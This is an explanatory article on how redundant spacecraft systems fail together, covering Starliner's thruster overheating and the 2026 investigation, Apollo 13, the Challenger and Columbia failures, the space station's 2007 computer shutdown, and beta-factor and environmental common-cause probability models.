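The investigators found three other problems with Starliner's propulsion system. Each affected the system's redundancy in a different way, and cooler doghouses would not have solved any of them.

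Helium pushes the propellants from their tanks towards the thrusters. In the service module it flows through eight manifolds, or branching sets of pipes, and seven of them leaked during the flight. According to SpaceQ, the most probable cause is a seal material that degrades when it meets the oxidizer. The size of the seals also contributed, because a rubber O-ring works only if its groove squeezes it firmly, and these did not fill their grooves well enough.

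The helium leaks came mainly from a shared design fault, so a ninth manifold with the same seals would probably have leaked too. The oxidizer was also a common stress, wearing down seals in one manifold after another. The leaks were less serious than the thruster shutdowns because they used up helium slowly, so controllers could watch the remaining supply and plan around it.

The deorbit burn lacked two-fault tolerance because of which engines, valves and supply lines it relies on and how they connect. No part was broken, so engineers could have tested each one by itself and found nothing wrong. New Space Economy reports that the programme accepted a formal exception and flew with a fault tolerance of one.

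In theory, Starliner could still survive one failure, but overheating could disable several thrusters together. The layout flaw and the heat problem had different causes, but their combined effect was therefore worse than either problem looked alone.

The last problem was in the crew module, which has 12 thrusters to control its descent after the service module separates. During the return, one of them failed to fire, leaving no spare for its control axis. Unlike the service module's thrusters, these use a single propellant that breaks down on a catalyst, so they have no oxidizer to boil. The backup worked and the capsule lost no performance, so the failure looked minor on the night of the landing. The 2026 report drew attention to what losing one more thruster would have meant.

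The leading theory is corrosion. Propellant left in a thruster can react with carbon dioxide to form carbazic acid, which attacks the metal. Emily B treats this as the established cause, while SpaceQ's summary of the investigation calls it a theory. If the theory is right, the other 11 thrusters may have had the same exposure even though they worked, because any of them could have held leftover propellant and air. The spare that saved the descent may therefore have been less independent of the failed thruster than it seemed.

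### Repairs and the next flight

In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency would not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes, the propulsion system was fully qualified, and NASA had carried out the appropriate recommendations from the investigation. At a June meeting of NASA's safety advisory panel, a NASA participant listed six anomalies still under investigation, including the overheating in the doghouses.

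By late September, NASA and Boeing had a plan. The next flight, Starliner-1, will carry cargo and no crew. NASA aimed for December 2026 or January 2027, and the launch is now due no earlier than January. If it goes well, astronauts could fly on Starliner-2 in mid-2028, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). The repairs will arrive in stages:

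| Problem | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in the doghouses | Barriers against outside heat, parts that conduct heat away from the thrusters, and a lower pulse rate | Thermal changes to be tested on Starliner-1 |
| Swollen Teflon in the valves | Redesigned poppet | After Starliner-1, before a crew flies |
| Helium leaks | New seal material and slightly larger seals | Seal replacement finished by February 2026 |
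| Corrosion in the crew module | New thrusters, and a flush with vacuum and nitrogen after each landing | New thrusters after Starliner-1 |

In ground tests, the thermal changes lowered thruster temperatures by about 100°F (roughly 55°C), Emily B reports. Because the thrusters share this heat stress, the changes should help all of them at once. In 2024 Stich thought such changes might be enough, because the thrusters worked well as long as nobody commanded them in a way that overheated them. NASA and Boeing have since decided to change the valve too. A sturdier valve would tolerate more heat if a future approach required more thruster firings than planned.

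Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) describes Starliner-1 as an engineering evaluation that will check the new thermal conditions and look for remaining risks. Controllers intend to use the thrusters heavily during the flight. Because Starliner-1 will fly before the valve redesign is complete, it can only test whether cooler doghouses keep the existing valves working. On the current plan, the redesigned valves will first fly with astronauts on board.

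## Why did ground tests and earlier flights miss the danger?

A qualification test is a ground test meant to show that a design works under flight conditions. A pass is good evidence only for the conditions the engineers included. Apollo's oxygen tanks and Starliner's thrusters had been through long test programmes, and both designs had flown before. But nobody had tested the tanks' heater switches at the voltage used on the launch pad, or the thrusters in the heat of the engines around them.

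### A switch for the wrong voltage

Each Apollo oxygen tank had two electric heaters, and each heater had a thermostatic switch that was supposed to cut the current at about 80°F (27°C). The spacecraft supplied 28 volts, so in 1962 North American specified 28-volt heaters for the tanks, which Beech Aircraft made. In 1965 North American revised the specification so that the launch site could run the heaters on 65 volts, which brought a full tank up to pressure faster. When Beech ordered switches for the new series of tanks, it did not change the voltage they had to handle.

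The switches were rated for 30 volts. They could carry the heater current at 65 volts while closed, but they could not safely interrupt it. When a switch opens, current can arc across the gap, and at 65 volts the arc welded the contacts together. The protection would therefore fail the first time a heater on launch-site power got hot enough to trigger it.

The Apollo 13 Review Board found that NASA, North American and Beech all overlooked the mismatch when they reviewed the documents. Their tests could not reveal it either. Beech technicians put the switch in an oven and checked that it opened and closed, but never with the heater's full current running through it. At the launch site, technicians checked that the switches were closed at −75°F as a tank warmed up, but not that they would open at 80°F.

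Normal use didn't reveal the danger because crews and technicians ran the heaters only when a tank was fairly full, and the cold oxygen kept the switches cool. In flight, a switch would have opened only if its tank was almost empty, which had never happened.

### Eight hours of heating

The switches finally had to open because of an unrelated fault. In October 1968, both tanks were on a shelf in another service module. Workers at North American's factory left one bolt in place when they tried to lift the shelf out, so the lifting fixture broke and the shelf dropped about 2 inches. Engineers calculated the forces, inspected the shelf and repeated several tests without finding a problem. But a short tube in tank 2's filling line probably fitted loosely already, and the jolt may have moved it out of place. The factory's tests did not use liquid oxygen, so they would not have revealed a leak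 there.

The loose tube caused trouble in March 1970, when technicians rehearsed the countdown at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. They normally emptied a tank by feeding oxygen gas in through one line to push the liquid out through another. During the rehearsal, this lowered tank 1 to about half full, as planned, but tank 2 only to 92%. The gas was probably leaking through the loose tube and back out of the tank instead of pushing the liquid out.

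On 27 March, after more failed attempts, the team decided to boil the oxygen off. According to the Apollo 13 Review Board's *Review and Analysis of Apollo 13 Accident*, they ran tank 2's heaters on 65 volts and switched on its fans an hour and a half later. After six hours the tank was still 35% full, so they began raising the pressure with warm gas and then releasing it. The tank was empty after five rounds, by which time the heaters had been on for about eight hours.

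The switches had probably welded shut early in that period. In later tests without working switches, parts of the heater assembly reached about 1,000°F (540°C). Heat like this could crack the Teflon insulation on the nearby fan wires or even burn it away completely. Three days later the team filled the tank to about 20% as a test, then used the heaters again to empty it.

Two instruments could have revealed the problem at the time. Ammeters on the heater control panel would have shown the current stopping if a switch had opened, but it never stopped. The temperature reading inside the tank also went off the top of its scale, a sign that the switches should already have opened. Nobody realized that the switches had failed to open, because the launch team assumed they were protecting the tank. The team also followed its instructions, which allowed 65 to 85 volts and set no time limit. The people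 who wrote those instructions did not know about the problem with the switches either.

The damage was hard to find afterwards because the wires were inside a welded tank, where nobody could inspect them. Engineers could apply 500 volts from outside to look for short circuits, but bare wires can pass that test if they are far enough apart. The tank showed no sign of trouble during the final countdown.

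### The decision to fly tank 2

NASA, North American and Beech discussed whether to replace the tank. They focused on the loose tube, which might have short-circuited the quantity gauge. Beech tested this and found that the short would release very little energy. The tank also filled normally in the test on 30 March. Replacing the shelf would have taken at least 45 hours and might have damaged something else, so they left the shelf in place.

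They were probably right about the tube, but the heating had damaged the tank. Many of the people involved did not know how long the heaters had been on, and those who did never considered that the heat might have caused damage. The Apollo 13 Review Board concluded that NASA would have replaced the tank if it had known about the long heating and the failed switches.

Project officials were also unaware of some useful facts and dismissed others. They did not hear about the dropped shelf. They knew that the tank had emptied normally at Beech in 1967, but they dismissed this because they thought Beech had used a different procedure. In fact, the last part of Beech's procedure was very similar, so the difference in results was good evidence that something inside the tank had since changed.

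The launch team changed the emptying procedure through the proper approval system, and the Board did not find that people had broken the rules. The team consulted the other organizations, mostly by telephone, but some of the information they exchanged was incomplete or wrong. NASA had also failed to recognize the tanks' deficiencies earlier, when it examined the service module's high-pressure oxygen system after the 1967 launch-pad fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts.

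### Did tank 1 have the same switches?

Tank 1 very probably had the same unsuitable switches, though the evidence is circumstantial. It had the next serial number after tank 2, and Beech had ordered the switches for the whole series.

If so, both tanks had the same design fault, and tank 1 escaped damage only because it emptied in a few minutes, so nobody needed to run its heaters for hours. If both tanks had been hard to empty, the same improvised procedure could have stripped the insulation in both, and the crew would have launched without a sound oxygen tank in the service module. The barriers between the two oxygen systems would not have helped, because the damage would have happened before launch.

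### Thrusters tested alone

Tests of Starliner's thrusters left out much of the heat they would meet in flight. According to New Space Economy, engineers tested them apart from the larger engines that sit beside them in the doghouses. They also cooled the thrusters artificially between test runs, which saved time but removed heat that would have built up in space.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that each run warms a thruster by 20 degrees and it loses only 5 degrees before the next run. By the start of the eleventh run, it is 150 degrees hotter than at the beginning. If technicians instead cool it back to its starting temperature after each run, it never gets more than 20 degrees hotter, no matter how many runs they do. A thruster could therefore pass many tests without getting hot enough for the Teflon in its valves to swell out of shape.

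In ground tests in the summer of 2024, Boeing put a new thruster through one of the most demanding sequences from launch to docking, with more than 1,000 pulses, including those for manual flying. The harsher firings that followed suggest that giving a single thruster the same commands did not make it as hot as one inside a crowded doghouse.

The flight data also had gaps. A thruster's pulse could be as short as 5 milliseconds, but the capsule recorded the pressure in the combustion chamber too infrequently to catch every pulse. At ten readings a second, for example, it would miss about 19 of every 20 pulses of that length. A low reading could mean a weak thruster, a faulty sensor, or a measurement taken while the pressure was rising or falling.

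### Warnings from two uncrewed flights

Thrusters failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights. On the first, in December 2019, the capsule's clock was wrong, so the thrusters fired far too much and the capsule entered the wrong orbit. Ten thrusters failed, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). But the three main problems NASA listed for the joint review team to investigate were two software errors and a loss of communication with the ground.

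The thrusters understandably got less attention than the clock error, which had kept the capsule from reaching the station. The error also seemed to explain why the thrusters had failed, since it had made them work much harder than planned. But the flight had shown that heavy use could disable many thrusters at once, and a difficult approach to the station can also require heavy use.

The second capsule reached the station in May 2022, but three of its rear-facing thrusters failed on the way. R&D World reports failures both as the capsule entered orbit and as it approached the station.

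New Space Economy reports that engineers, working from sparse data, blamed these early failures on faulty sensors. This diagnosis was reassuring because a thruster with a bad sensor may still work properly. It also made the failures look like separate small faults, which spare thrusters cover well. But several sensors failing on one flight would itself have been a reason to look for a common cause.

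When NASA administrator Isaacman released the 2026 report, he said earlier investigations had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a problem as "an unexplained anomaly", according to Aerospace America. He said that in some cases they had even got the immediate cause wrong.

However, tests before the 2019 flight had indicated that thruster temperatures "could exceed qualification limits", according to the investigation report, which The Space Review quotes. NASA accepted the risk of thruster problems on the crewed flight without resolving this. The investigators concluded that the decision had misrepresented the severity of the thermal risk and its potential effect on the mission. Better tests alone might therefore not have prevented the problem, which was partly a failure to act on a warning.

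### What the investigators blamed

The Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office responsible for Starliner, at first investigated the 2024 flight itself. NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025, and the team finished its report that November. The three root causes it named are all organizational, as Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) sets out:

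- NASA's hands-off approach to the contract limited what it knew about Starliner's development.
- Boeing's systems engineering, the work of making the parts function as a whole, was inadequate. It also relied on subcontractors without supervising them enough, which left gaps in hardware qualification.
- The Commercial Crew Program's culture put the success of its providers ahead of technical rigour.

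The hands-off approach came from the way NASA bought the capsule. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The companies designed and owned their spacecraft, and NASA supervised the work less closely than it had on earlier programmes. One result, according to New Space Economy, was that NASA's teams often assumed Boeing was holding its subcontractors to strict standards, while Boeing believed NASA was accepting the risks of the design.

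During design reviews, engineers also missed several times that the deorbit system lacked two-fault tolerance, partly because they inspected complicated diagrams by hand instead of using automated tools.

NASA had wanted two different capsules so that astronauts could still reach the station if one was grounded, and having both meant Dragon could bring Starliner's crew home. But Aerospace America reports that the desire for two providers sometimes overrode concerns about Starliner's technical problems.

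Schedule pressure made this worse. The Space Review reports that in 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the planned launch was less than six months away. A long new series of tests is hard to justify when launch always seems close. SpaceQ quotes the investigators' finding that this pressure limited work to reduce risk and wore down the workforce.

Isaacman took much of the responsibility on behalf of NASA, which had managed the contract, accepted the vehicle and launched the crew. He also criticized the decision not to declare a mishap after the flight, even though the cost had exceeded the $2 million threshold a hundredfold. NASASpaceflight reported that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced that decision.

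Boeing thanked NASA for the investigation and did not dispute the findings. It said it had made "substantial progress" in correcting the technical problems and had "driven significant cultural changes". NASASpaceflight noted that the statement did not address the criticism of leadership.

The investigators recommended testing the propulsion system fully assembled, with realistic heat and firing patterns, and recording its data more often. By June 2026 NASA had set up a team to make sure a complete qualification plan was in place before the next flight, according to Spaceflight Now. Emily B reports that Starliner will also get a flight recorder with a higher recording rate.

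### How much past success proved

Apollo's testers missed a rare ground operation, while Starliner's missed the heat of the assembled vehicle. Starliner's gap was easier to foresee, because every approach to the station would involve neighbouring engines firing repeatedly, but finding it required an expensive test of many parts together. Nobody in 1965 could have predicted Apollo's loose tube and eight hours of heating, and even a perfect simulation of a Moon flight would have left them out. Apollo's fault would still have been much cheaper to find, because an engineer could have exposed it on a workbench with a 65-volt supply and one hot switch.

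Before Apollo 13, six crewed flights had carried 12 oxygen tanks of essentially the same design, and all of them worked. That is a short record, since even with a one-in-five chance of failure per tank, all 12 would work about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). More importantly, the launch team had never before used the emptying procedure it used on Apollo 13's tank 2, so the earlier flights hadn't tested whether it would damage a tank.

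Starliner's record was weaker because its thrusters had failed on both earlier flights. The capsule still landed safely each time, which showed that it could survive losing some thrusters but did not show how many the next approach would disable.

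## Which other spacecraft lost their spares to one shared condition?

Several Space Shuttle flights, two of them fatal, each lost redundant equipment to a single cause. The International Space Station lost its redundant Russian control computers all at once in 2007. The shared conditions behind these failures included corrosion, cold, hot gas and damp.

### The Shuttle's three hydraulic systems

The Shuttle orbiter needed hydraulic power to move the control surfaces on its wings and tail. This power came from three auxiliary power units (APUs), small hydrazine-fueled turbines, each driving the pump for one of three hydraulic systems. According to NASA's *Auxiliary Power Units*, the APUs were "identical but independent" and unconnected, although all three sat in the rear fuselage. Hernandez, Martinez and colleagues, in *Selected Lessons Learned in Space Shuttle Orbiter Propulsion and Power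 Subsystems*, likewise call the three hydraulic systems "completely independent".

Two of the three APUs caught fire as the orbiter Columbia returned from STS-9 in 1983, and both exploded after landing. Hernandez and other NASA engineers trace the fires to hydrazine fuel that leaked through cracks in the injector stems, the tubes that carried it into each APU's gas generator. The cracks formed by stress corrosion cracking, which develops when metal under tension stays in contact with something corrosive, in this case hydrazine's breakdown products.

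To save time, testers had qualified the APU by running it for as many hours as it would run in service, without the months-long breaks between missions. During those breaks, a real APU stood idle in Florida's humid, salty air, where the corrosion could continue. Leaving out the breaks hid this corrosion, much as cooling Starliner's thrusters between test runs later hid the build-up of heat.

Each of the two APUs had its own crack, so the fire probably did not spread from one to the other. The third APU had the same design and may have escaped only because its stem was in better condition. NASA later tested an improved APU, leaving it idle for three to four months at a time in simulated Florida air. Engineers also coated the injectors with chromium to protect them, but the coating tended to flake.

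A simpler failure had affected one of the APUs on the Shuttle's first flight, in 1981. Its gas generator had two heaters, one a backup for the other, in a single cavity filled with argon, which carried heat away from them. A weld cracked, the argon escaped, and both heaters overheated and melted. Engineers then gave each heater its own cavity. Such separation would not have prevented the STS-9 fires, because the weakness was inside each APU.

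Columbia lost all three of its hydraulic systems in 2003. A piece of foam had made a hole in its left wing during launch, and hot gas entered through it when the orbiter returned to the atmosphere on 1 February. The pipes of all three systems ran close together in parts of that wing, including the wheel well (NASA, 2008).

At 13:53:10 Greenwich time, temperature sensors on the hydraulic lines in the left wing began to fail. The autopilot kept the orbiter under control for another six minutes, using the wing surfaces and small thrusters to counter the growing drag on the damaged side. At about 13:59:37 the nose pitched up and the orbiter went out of control. Computer data from 25 seconds later showed zero pressure and empty reservoirs in all three hydraulic systems, although the APUs were still running. Switch positions in the wreckage indicate that the pilot then tried to restart two of the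 APUs, probably because the crew suspected a fault in them. The orbiter broke apart within seconds, and all seven astronauts died.

No instrument recorded the moment the pressure failed, so the investigators had to infer it. In simulations, a sudden pitch-up was the best explanation for an alarm that sounded nine seconds after control was lost. Ground video also showed a change in the orbiter's trail two seconds before the nearest visible debris loss, which makes it less likely that a large piece of wing breaking off was the trigger. The investigators called the loss of hydraulic pressure the "probable proximal cause" of the loss of control.

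Keeping the pipes apart might have given the crew very little extra time. The control surfaces could no longer correct for the damage to the wing, and four thrusters were firing continuously and would have run out of propellant within 30 seconds. Columbia is good evidence that three separate systems can share one vulnerable place, but it only weakly supports the idea that a different layout would have saved the crew.

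NASA's investigators recommended that designers of future spacecraft separate critical functions as far as possible and protect individual parts well where separation isn't possible. Hernandez and colleagues suggest giving each control surface its own small hydraulic supply or an electric motor. Either would eliminate long pipes from a central source, though power cables would still need separate routes.

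### Two O-rings in one joint

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster. Each booster had four sections stacked end to end, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The secondary ring was meant to hold the gas if the primary failed.

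When the booster ignited, the pressure inside bent the metal parts of the joint apart and widened the gap that both rings had to fill. In the joint that failed, the gap grew by an estimated 0.029 inches (0.7 mm) at the primary ring and 0.017 inches (0.4 mm) at the secondary.

Both rings were also cold. Warm rubber springs back quickly enough to follow a widening gap, but cold rubber springs back more slowly. The investigators tested this on a small-scale version of the joint, with the rings tightly squeezed at the start. The joint did not seal at 25°F (−4°C) and was unreliable at 40 and 50°F. It sealed consistently, with no gas getting past, only at 55°F (13°C). On launch morning the joints were at about 31°F. The coldest on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight soot had blown past a primary ring and heat had affected the secondary behind it.

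Adding the spare ring had made the movement worse. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had based the joint on that of the Titan III rocket, which used one ring. Fitting a second ring required a longer metal lip, which bent more easily under pressure. In the original proposal, the two rings pressed against different surfaces, so the same manufacturing error was less likely to affect both. Thiokol dropped this arrangement because the joint would have needed pins that could pop out at ignition, and because two matching seals were easier to assemble. The original arrangement might have coped better with the movement, but both rings would still have been rubber and equally cold.

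The leak test for the spare could also cause damage. Technicians pumped air between the rings, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded them from the burning fuel. On the first nine flights, when the test pressure was 50 or 100 psi, inspectors found one damaged or leaking seal in the joints between booster sections. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 psi in 1984, they found such problems on more than half the flights. NASA had also changed the putty a few months earlier, so the higher pressure may not explain the whole increase, but a Thiokol engineer who analysed the history blamed the pressure, not the putty.

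Engineers learned about the movement long before the accident, from a 1977 pressure test in which the joint opened when it should have closed. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In 1980 NASA still classified the joint as 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the Shuttle but that it had a backup. NASA noted in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum.

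NASA removed the R in December 1982. Its rules required a backup for most systems, so in March 1983 managers approved a waiver to let the Shuttle keep flying. Several of them later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that they had still considered the secondary ring a working spare unless the parts of a joint fitted unusually badly. They based this on the shape of the metal parts and ignored the effect of temperature on the rubber. Some documents kept the old 1R label long afterward.

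In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers about a joint at a booster's nozzle where the primary O-ring had never sealed and hot gas had eroded the secondary, its spare. The secondary had held, but Boisjoly (1985) wrote in *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality* that if the same thing happened in a joint between booster sections, the outcome would be "a jump ball". The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol engineers warned about the cold, but the company's executives and NASA's project managers rejected calls for a delay, according to NASA's *Power to Explore*.

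The cause of the secondary ring's failure is still uncertain. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives left open whether it was the joint's movement combined with stiff rubber or ice inside the joint. Seven inches of rain had fallen while Challenger stood on the launch pad.

The Shuttle next flew in 1988, with a redesigned joint. The new joint had an extra metal lip that limited movement, heaters that kept the rubber warm, and a third O-ring. The lip and heaters reduced the stresses that all the rings shared, which a third ring alone would not have done.

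### An "off" signal for three computers

On 13 June 2007, three Russian computers that controlled the space station's orientation shut down together. Each had three redundant lanes, a NASA spokesman told TechNewsWorld, and the crew could at first restore only one lane on each. The failure also stopped the autopilot from firing the thrusters that would hold the station steady when the Space Shuttle Atlantis left.

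The crew had attached a new American section of truss with solar panels about a minute before the failure, according to a NASA official quoted in Spaceflight's *Legacy of ISS Computer Crisis* (2008), and engineers on both sides at first thought the two events were connected. Senior Russian officials announced that the panels had caused an electrical surge. They were wrong, but the timing made it reasonable to investigate the panels first.

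IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007), which draws on internal NASA reports, says the failure was eventually traced to a power-monitoring device between the electrical supply and the computers. To protect the computers from dangerous surges, the device could send a "power off" command through wiring that reached all three. Its connector pins were wet and corroded, and one of the command wires had short-circuited, so the computers received a false command to shut down.

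The water probably came from a faulty dehumidifier nearby. It kept switching on and off, releasing bursts of water vapour, and its cold air sometimes chilled the cables enough for the vapour to condense on them.

The crew fixed the problem before they knew its cause. They suspected that the monitor was passing on false commands, so they bypassed it on two of the computers with jumper cables, and the system was working again by 19 June. The bypass left the computers without protection from a real surge. The cosmonauts Fyodor Yurchikhin and Oleg Kotov found the corrosion weeks later, when they took the equipment apart.

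In August the crew installed replacement units supplied by the European Space Agency and used a spare reference book and tape to build a barrier against the cold air. These steps dealt mainly with the damp. The crew then removed the jumper cables. Without that bypass, one false command could presumably still have reached all three computers if the new connector had corroded too.

James Oberg, a former NASA mission controller who wrote the IEEE Spectrum account, thought the same failure on the way to Mars would probably have been fatal. Near Earth, the station had time, replacement parts and a visiting spacecraft.

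### Backups that still worked

While the Russian computers were down, the station relied partly on Atlantis's thrusters, according to Route Fifty's *NASA helps review space station failure* (2007). Another docked Shuttle took over stabilization during the August repair. The Shuttles were a different kind of backup because their computers and thrusters did not depend on the corroded connector. They were also temporary, and NASA said it might have to extend Atlantis's stay if the station's computers did not recover.

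Separation inside a spacecraft can also work. In July 1999, about five seconds after Columbia lifted off on the STS-93 mission, a short circuit lowered the voltage on one of its electrical buses, the main lines that distribute power. Each of the three main engines had two control units. The centre engine lost one of them and the right engine lost its backup, according to NASA. The other unit on each engine kept working, and Columbia reached orbit, though 7 miles too low because of a separate hydrogen leak.

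One cause had therefore disabled two redundant controllers, each on a different engine. The surviving controllers presumably drew power from another bus. For the rest of the climb, those two engines had no spare controller, and losing either remaining one would have led to a catastrophic abort. Investigators suspected that a wire's insulation had worn through against a rough screw head, according to *Short Circuiting the Controller*.

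### How the four failures spread

None of the four failures fits neatly under one label, and the second-best label is often plausible:

| Case | Best label | Where it is disputable |
|---|---|---|
| STS-9's power units | Shared design fault in the injector stems | The cracks also needed corrosive fuel products and time, which were a common stress |
| Challenger's O-rings | Mixture of common stress (cold and movement) and shared design fault (the joint) | Gas that got past the primary ring may have helped to destroy the secondary, which would be a propagating failure |
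| Columbia's hydraulics | Common stress from hot gas in the wing | The damage began with a broken part of the spacecraft, so it also resembles a propagating failure |
| The station's computers | Common stress from one false command | The fault began in the power monitor and spread through the wiring, and the design allowed this |

The station's computers are the hardest to classify. The weakness was in a line that connected them. The damp did not damage the computers, and they did not share a defect. Common stress is the closest label because a false "off" command is similar to a surge on a shared power line, but a reader who cares most about where the trouble started could reasonably call it a propagating failure.

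The labels matter because each kind of failure needs a different fix. Moving the station's computers to separate rooms would not have helped if the same command line still reached all of them. Moving the APUs farther apart would not have stopped cracks from forming in them either. But more distance between Columbia's hydraulic systems might have kept at least one working a little longer.

Columbia's three hydraulic systems also depended on a heat shield that had no backup. The Shuttle's 1977 requirements, which the Challenger commission quoted, exempted the heat shield from needing one. Having three hydraulic systems could protect the crew against a leak or a failed pump, but heat entering the wing could disable all three.

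### The spares nobody remembers

These four cases can't show how often spares fail, because they come from a search for spares that failed. Calculating a rate would require counting every time a primary unit failed, including the times its spare took over. If primary units failed 100 times and the spare worked 96 times, the spares' failure rate would be 4%, but a list of only the four accidents would make it look like 100%.

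Engineering records do include some successes. Hernandez and colleagues mention a hydraulic system that leaked during the launch of STS-76 and an APU that shut down early on STS-79, and both crews returned safely. But their paper covers only the lessons they thought most useful for future spacecraft, and it leaves out problems that nobody had explained. In 1984 an engineer cited to NASA the Titan rocket's record of more than a thousand pressurized joints without a failure, but that record is far less well known than the loss of Challenger.

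The missing records can also make spares look better than they are. The APU on STS-79 shut down when one speed sensor failed, though a single sensor failure should not have stopped it. Two of its sensors had reversed wiring, an error introduced with a new controller in 1993. The manufacturer's tests missed the error because the test equipment had been altered to match the incorrect wiring. The APU therefore had less redundancy than its designers intended, but it flew successfully and the problem stayed hidden until a sensor failed in 1996.

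## How do engineers estimate and reduce the risk of spares failing together?

Engineers use simple probability models to estimate how often spares will fail together. The models describe how much more likely one unit is to fail when another already has, and they help engineers decide whether to add another spare or change something the existing ones share.

### A fixed share of failures

The simplest of these, the beta-factor model, dates from 1975. It assumes that a fixed fraction of a unit's failures, written β (beta), strikes all the redundant units at once, while the rest affect only that unit. If each unit fails with probability p, a common cause disables them all with probability βp, and each unit can also fail by itself with probability (1 − β)p. A crew with two units loses both if the common cause strikes or if each happens to fail by itself:

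P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The formula is approximate because it counts twice the very small chance that both things happen on the same mission.

As an illustration, suppose that each unit fails once in 100 missions (p = 0.01) and that a tenth of those failures have a common cause (β = 0.1):

(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108

With independent failures the answer would be 0.0001, so the pair fails together almost 11 times as often as the simple multiplication implies. A third unit hardly helps:

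| Identical units | Chance of losing all if independent | Chance of losing all if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |

The third unit cuts the risk by only about 7%, because it protects against separate failures, which were already a small part of the total. Adding more identical units can't bring the risk below βp, which is 0.001 here. Halving β to 0.05 lowers the risk much more, to about 0.00059 with just two units.

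A β of 0.1 is realistic. In the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) says common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. Jones also concludes that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little reliability.

The model is crude for large groups because it allows a common cause to disable only every unit or none. Starliner, for example, lost five thrusters out of 28. Engineers who need more detail can use the alpha-factor model, which has a separate number for the share of failure events that disable exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on.

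### Hot missions and cool missions

β measures how strongly failures are linked without identifying the link. When engineers suspect a particular shared environment, such as a hot compartment, they can put it into the calculation directly.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a compartment overheats on 2% of missions. Each of the two units inside has a 0.5 chance of failing when it is hot and a 0.001 chance otherwise. Suppose too that heat is the only link between them, so that at any given temperature they fail independently. The chance that a particular unit fails is

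(0.02 × 0.5) + (0.98 × 0.001) = 0.01098

and the chance that both fail is

(0.02 × 0.5²) + (0.98 × 0.001²) ≈ 0.00500

Each unit therefore fails on about 1.1% of missions, and both fail on about 0.5%. An engineer who knew only the 1.1% figure and assumed the failures were independent would expect both to fail on about 0.012% of missions (0.01098²). The true risk is about 41 times as high.

Almost all the joint failures happen on hot missions, so one unit's failure is evidence that the other is at higher risk. Once a unit has failed, there is a 91% chance that the compartment is hot and about a 46% chance that the other unit fails too.

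The same thing happens with other numbers. Let q be a unit's chance of failing under the conditions of a particular mission, and p the average of q over all missions. The chance of losing both units is the average of q², and

average of q² = p² + variance of q

The variance measures how much q changes from mission to mission. If conditions never change, the variance is zero and the simple multiplication is correct. Any shared variation makes joint failures more common, even if each unit's average failure rate stays the same.

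Engineers who tested the units only in a cool compartment would find that each failed once in 1,000 trials. They would predict a joint failure once in a million missions, but the real rate was once in 200.

The two models can give the same risk for two units but different risks for three. With a β of about 0.45, both give a 0.5% chance of losing a pair. A third unit brings almost no benefit in the β model, but in the environment model it has an even chance of surviving the heat, so it halves the risk to 0.25%. Which model is right depends on whether the heat wrecks everything in the compartment or only makes failures more likely, and data on pairs alone can't determine that.

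### Where the numbers come from

NASA estimates the risk of a whole mission with a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, work out which other failures would have to follow, and give each a probability. They usually treat a common-cause failure as a separate event in the calculation. NASA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide* describes the method, and appendices to the second edition (NASA, 2011) introduce Bayesian inference, a way to combine general data with a few observations of a particular system.

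Much of the general data comes from nuclear power. Reactors have many redundant pumps, valves and generators, and Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of their common-cause failures for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest estimates. When motor-driven pumps fail to start, about 1.1% of the failure events disable two pumps. Each of these events counts as two pump failures, while an ordinary event counts as one, so β for a pair is about 2%.

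The figure depends heavily on the cause of the failure. For the same pumps, it is about 3.5% for environmental causes, such as abnormal temperature, vibration or debris. Ma and colleagues compare the estimates, across all types of component, that analysts start from before they add data on a particular component. Compared with the general estimates, those for environmental causes are two to three times as high, those for design and manufacturing errors are 40–80% higher, and those for faults that begin inside a component, such as wear, are about half as high. This supports the concern about shared environments, though the figures by cause are fairly uncertain because they mix very different components.

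These estimates by cause are meant for judging real events. If a pump fails because of heat, the regulator wants to know how likely the same heat was to disable the spare. The NRC's handbook for this work, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), covers common-cause modelling, human error and the chances of recovery.

The starting estimates also vary by type of component. Those for strainers, which keep debris out of water systems, are two to three times the general estimates, while those for pumps and generators are 40–70% lower. It is therefore hard to justify using a single β for every part of a spacecraft.

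Nuclear data are also becoming sparser. The database recorded 32.8 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 but only 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Only two of the events in those last four years were complete failures of a redundant group. If the true average is two every four years, more than a quarter of four-year periods would have either none or at least four by chance. Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become steadily harder to make and think a new method may be necessary.

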